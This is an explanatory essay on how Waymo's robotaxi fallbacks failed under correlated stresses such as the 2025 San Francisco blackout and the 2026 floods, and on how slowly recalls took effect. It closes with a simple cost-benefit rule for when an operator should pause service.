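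Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to assistants. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars rely more on their own decisions at dark signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars in a region-wide outage no longer need to contact an assistant at such junctions. In the invented fleet, if each car sent a request once every 30 minutes instead of every 10, there would be 20 requests a minute, which a capacity of 30 a minute could handle.

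The company has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On the day of the blackout, service was suspended 55 minutes after the surge. An alert could eliminate most of the delay in noticing the surge, but not the delay in deciding how to respond.

These changes deal only with dark traffic lights. A surge of questions about fallen trees or flooded streets would still reach the same staff, and if a car crosses a dark junction without sending a question to staff, nobody is there to catch a mistake.

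### Why extremes defeat several fallbacks at once

An operator that assumes faults are independent can assign a few staff to many cars. Suppose each of the 600 cars normally needs help once every 100 minutes. Staff would then receive an average of 6 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If they can clear 30 a minute, they seem to have a very large margin, because more than 30 requests would practically never arrive in one minute by chance.

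The blackout in the example makes every car send requests ten times as often, all for the same reason, and the margin of almost ten standard deviations disappears in minutes. Years of ordinary data would not show this risk, because they contain only small random peaks from unrelated problems.

Extra staff would help, but the same event may also have damaged other fallbacks. In San Francisco:

| Fallback | What the blackout did to it |
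|---|---|
| Ask a remote assistant | Many cars asked at once |
| Return to the depot | Some of Waymo's facilities lost power |
| Pull over | Streets were already congested |
| Let the city report a blocked road | Callers waited on hold for up to 53 minutes |
| Send somebody to move the car | The retrieval crews had to use the same streets, and firefighters were busy |

Smith points out that if the power failure had also taken down the mobile networks, the cars could not have received remote help. Waymo may have backup connections, but losing communications is a foreseeable effect of an earthquake or major storm.

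A fault in the operator's own systems can have the same effect without any disaster. In April 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods. The software patch didn’t work*.

The safest fallbacks are therefore those that need the least outside help. A car that can find a safe place to stop by itself doesn't add to the queue for help. Where outside help is unavoidable, the operator needs enough capacity to help the whole fleet at once, which is expensive because nearly all of it will be idle on an ordinary day. At the hearing, city supervisors asked Waymo for staffing that could expand in an emergency. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw the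 outage as a reason to regulate remote assistance.

Without that capacity, the work falls to public responders. Carroll complained that city responders had become a default roadside assistance service for the cars, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its vehicles.

### The floods of 2026

Floods tested another fallback, operating limits that keep cars away from hazards they can't handle. An empty Waymo car entered floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 and was swept into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo tightened its limits that day, and on 24 April its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles.

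In that first response, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood, according to the recall report it filed with NHTSA. The response did not change how a car behaved when it met water. In its reply on 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report.

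Nine days later, storms struck Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* dates this incident to 20 May and Waymo's announcement of a halt to the next day, though some later accounts date the incident to 21 May. A different Waymo car drove a local reporter through flooded roads several times before leaving the reporter stranded.

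The limits failed in Atlanta partly because the warning came too late. The Next Web reports that the streets flooded before the US National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. The limits also targeted higher-speed roads, and the stuck car was in Midtown, so it may not have been on the kind of road Waymo meant.

The same approach worked much better when an official warning arrived in time, because an operating limit based on warnings cannot take effect before the warning is issued. Early on 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a severe flash flood warning and resumed it when the danger had eased, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

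After the incident in Atlanta, Waymo halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already paused service in San Antonio, and it did the same in Nashville within days. It also planned more software safeguards, but the two that AccuWeather describes are further restrictions: better rules for operating in heavy rain, and less access to areas where flash floods could occur.

The next big test was a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, which dropped 58.7 mm of rain on the city centre, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly the total for an average November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had watched the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand. It stopped the rest at about 11 am, when the streets were already flooding. The mayor said at least five Waymo cars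 had got stuck.

One of the robotaxis stopped with a passenger at a completely flooded junction. Staff spent half an hour trying to move it before guiding it remotely into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that another blocked traffic at a flooded junction beside a park. The car in San Antonio had carried on when it should have stopped. Stopping was safer for these cars' passengers, but both cars blocked other traffic.

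Waymo knew the storm was coming and chose to keep part of its fleet running. Service returned the next day. When more storms approached the following week, the company paused service at 4 am on 23 November, before the worst weather arrived. Its stated reason, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, was to keep roads clear for "first responders, emergency crews, and essential municipal operations".

Waymo doesn't appear to have announced a final remedy for the flood recall by early December 2026, more than seven months after the San Antonio incident. It may have improved the software in the meantime, but it shut the service down in November, which suggests that it did not yet trust its cars to handle flooded streets.

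### Restriction and repair

Restricting a fleet is much faster than repairing it, because a restriction needs only a decision and a message to the cars. A repair has to go through all the stages of the time budget, from finding the cause to rolling out a tested change.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives unusually complete dates for one repair. Some Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. More than five of those weeks passed before the committee made its decision.

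The last 12 days were a deliberate delay. Waymo releases software in stages so that a faulty update doesn't reach every car at once. The school bus fault shows why this is wise, because it came from an earlier update that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. After that update, some cars wrongly classified themselves as blocking the bus and needing to move.

Three other faults followed a similar pattern:

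| Fault | Restriction | Repair | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Same day | No final remedy announced by early December | Car stuck in Atlanta a month later |
| Freeway construction zones, May 2026 | One day after seven cars entered closed lanes | Complete six weeks after the incident | Eleven closed-lane incidents from October to 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Mid-November | Still in development at the end of November | None reported by the end of November |

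NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the dates for the May incident. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began updating its software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

This was Waymo's second attempt, as it had already restricted freeway driving in April after six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. It lifted that restriction after taking steps to improve the cars' awareness of closures, but then cars in another city got into construction zones by another route. In both cases, the fix seems to have worked better on the version of the problem that engineers had seen than on the next one.

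The June repair didn't last either. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The resulting recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

The school bus fix has raised similar doubts. In November 2026, US regulators opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the violations they were examining came after Waymo had reported the remedy complete, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The date a company finishes installing an update is therefore a poor measure of when its cars have adapted. The date the failures stop is a better measure, but nobody can know it until some time has passed.

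Restricting a system can also be slow if people hesitate to do it. Waymo showed in May that it could restrict its freeway service in a day, but in the autumn it ended the service about seven weeks after the start of the period in which the new incidents occurred. It acted nationwide only after California banned its cars from the state's freeways on 17 November. A company that sees one incident at a time may reasonably treat the first few as isolated. It faces the same trade-off between early detection and false alarms as any change detector.

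### What stopping costs

Operators don't suspend service at every sign of rain because passengers would have to find another way home, often in bad weather. By May 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week, or roughly 70,000 a day, though a pause in one city affects only some of these. A pause may also make passengers less safe if they switch to ordinary taxis, because Waymo's reported rate of serious crashes is lower, but not if they stay at home, as San Francisco advised during the blackout.

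Stopping a fleet also takes time. After Waymo suspended its service on the day of the blackout, its cars still had to finish trips, find parking places or travel back to depots in groups through congested streets. If an operator waits until streets flood before suspending service, its cars have to drive back through the floodwater.

A simple rule shows how cautious an operator should be. Let *C* be the cost of a pause, *L* the harm that a pause would prevent if the flood comes, and *p* the probability of the flood. Pausing is worthwhile if:

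*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose it costs an operator $1 million to stop its cars for a day, and a flood would cause $20 million of harm that stopping them would prevent. The operator should then stop them whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. When the chance is just above 5%, about 19 out of 20 stops will turn out to be unnecessary, so an operator that never stops its cars unnecessarily is probably not stopping them often enough.

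The company and the city may disagree about the threshold because they face different losses. Waymo loses fares when it pauses, but if it keeps going and its cars block the streets, much of the harm falls on firefighters, ambulance patients and other drivers. In the example, a company that bore only a quarter of the $20 million would not pause until the chance of a flood reached 20%. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve the disagreement, but liability for blocked roads or a regulator with the power to order a pause could.
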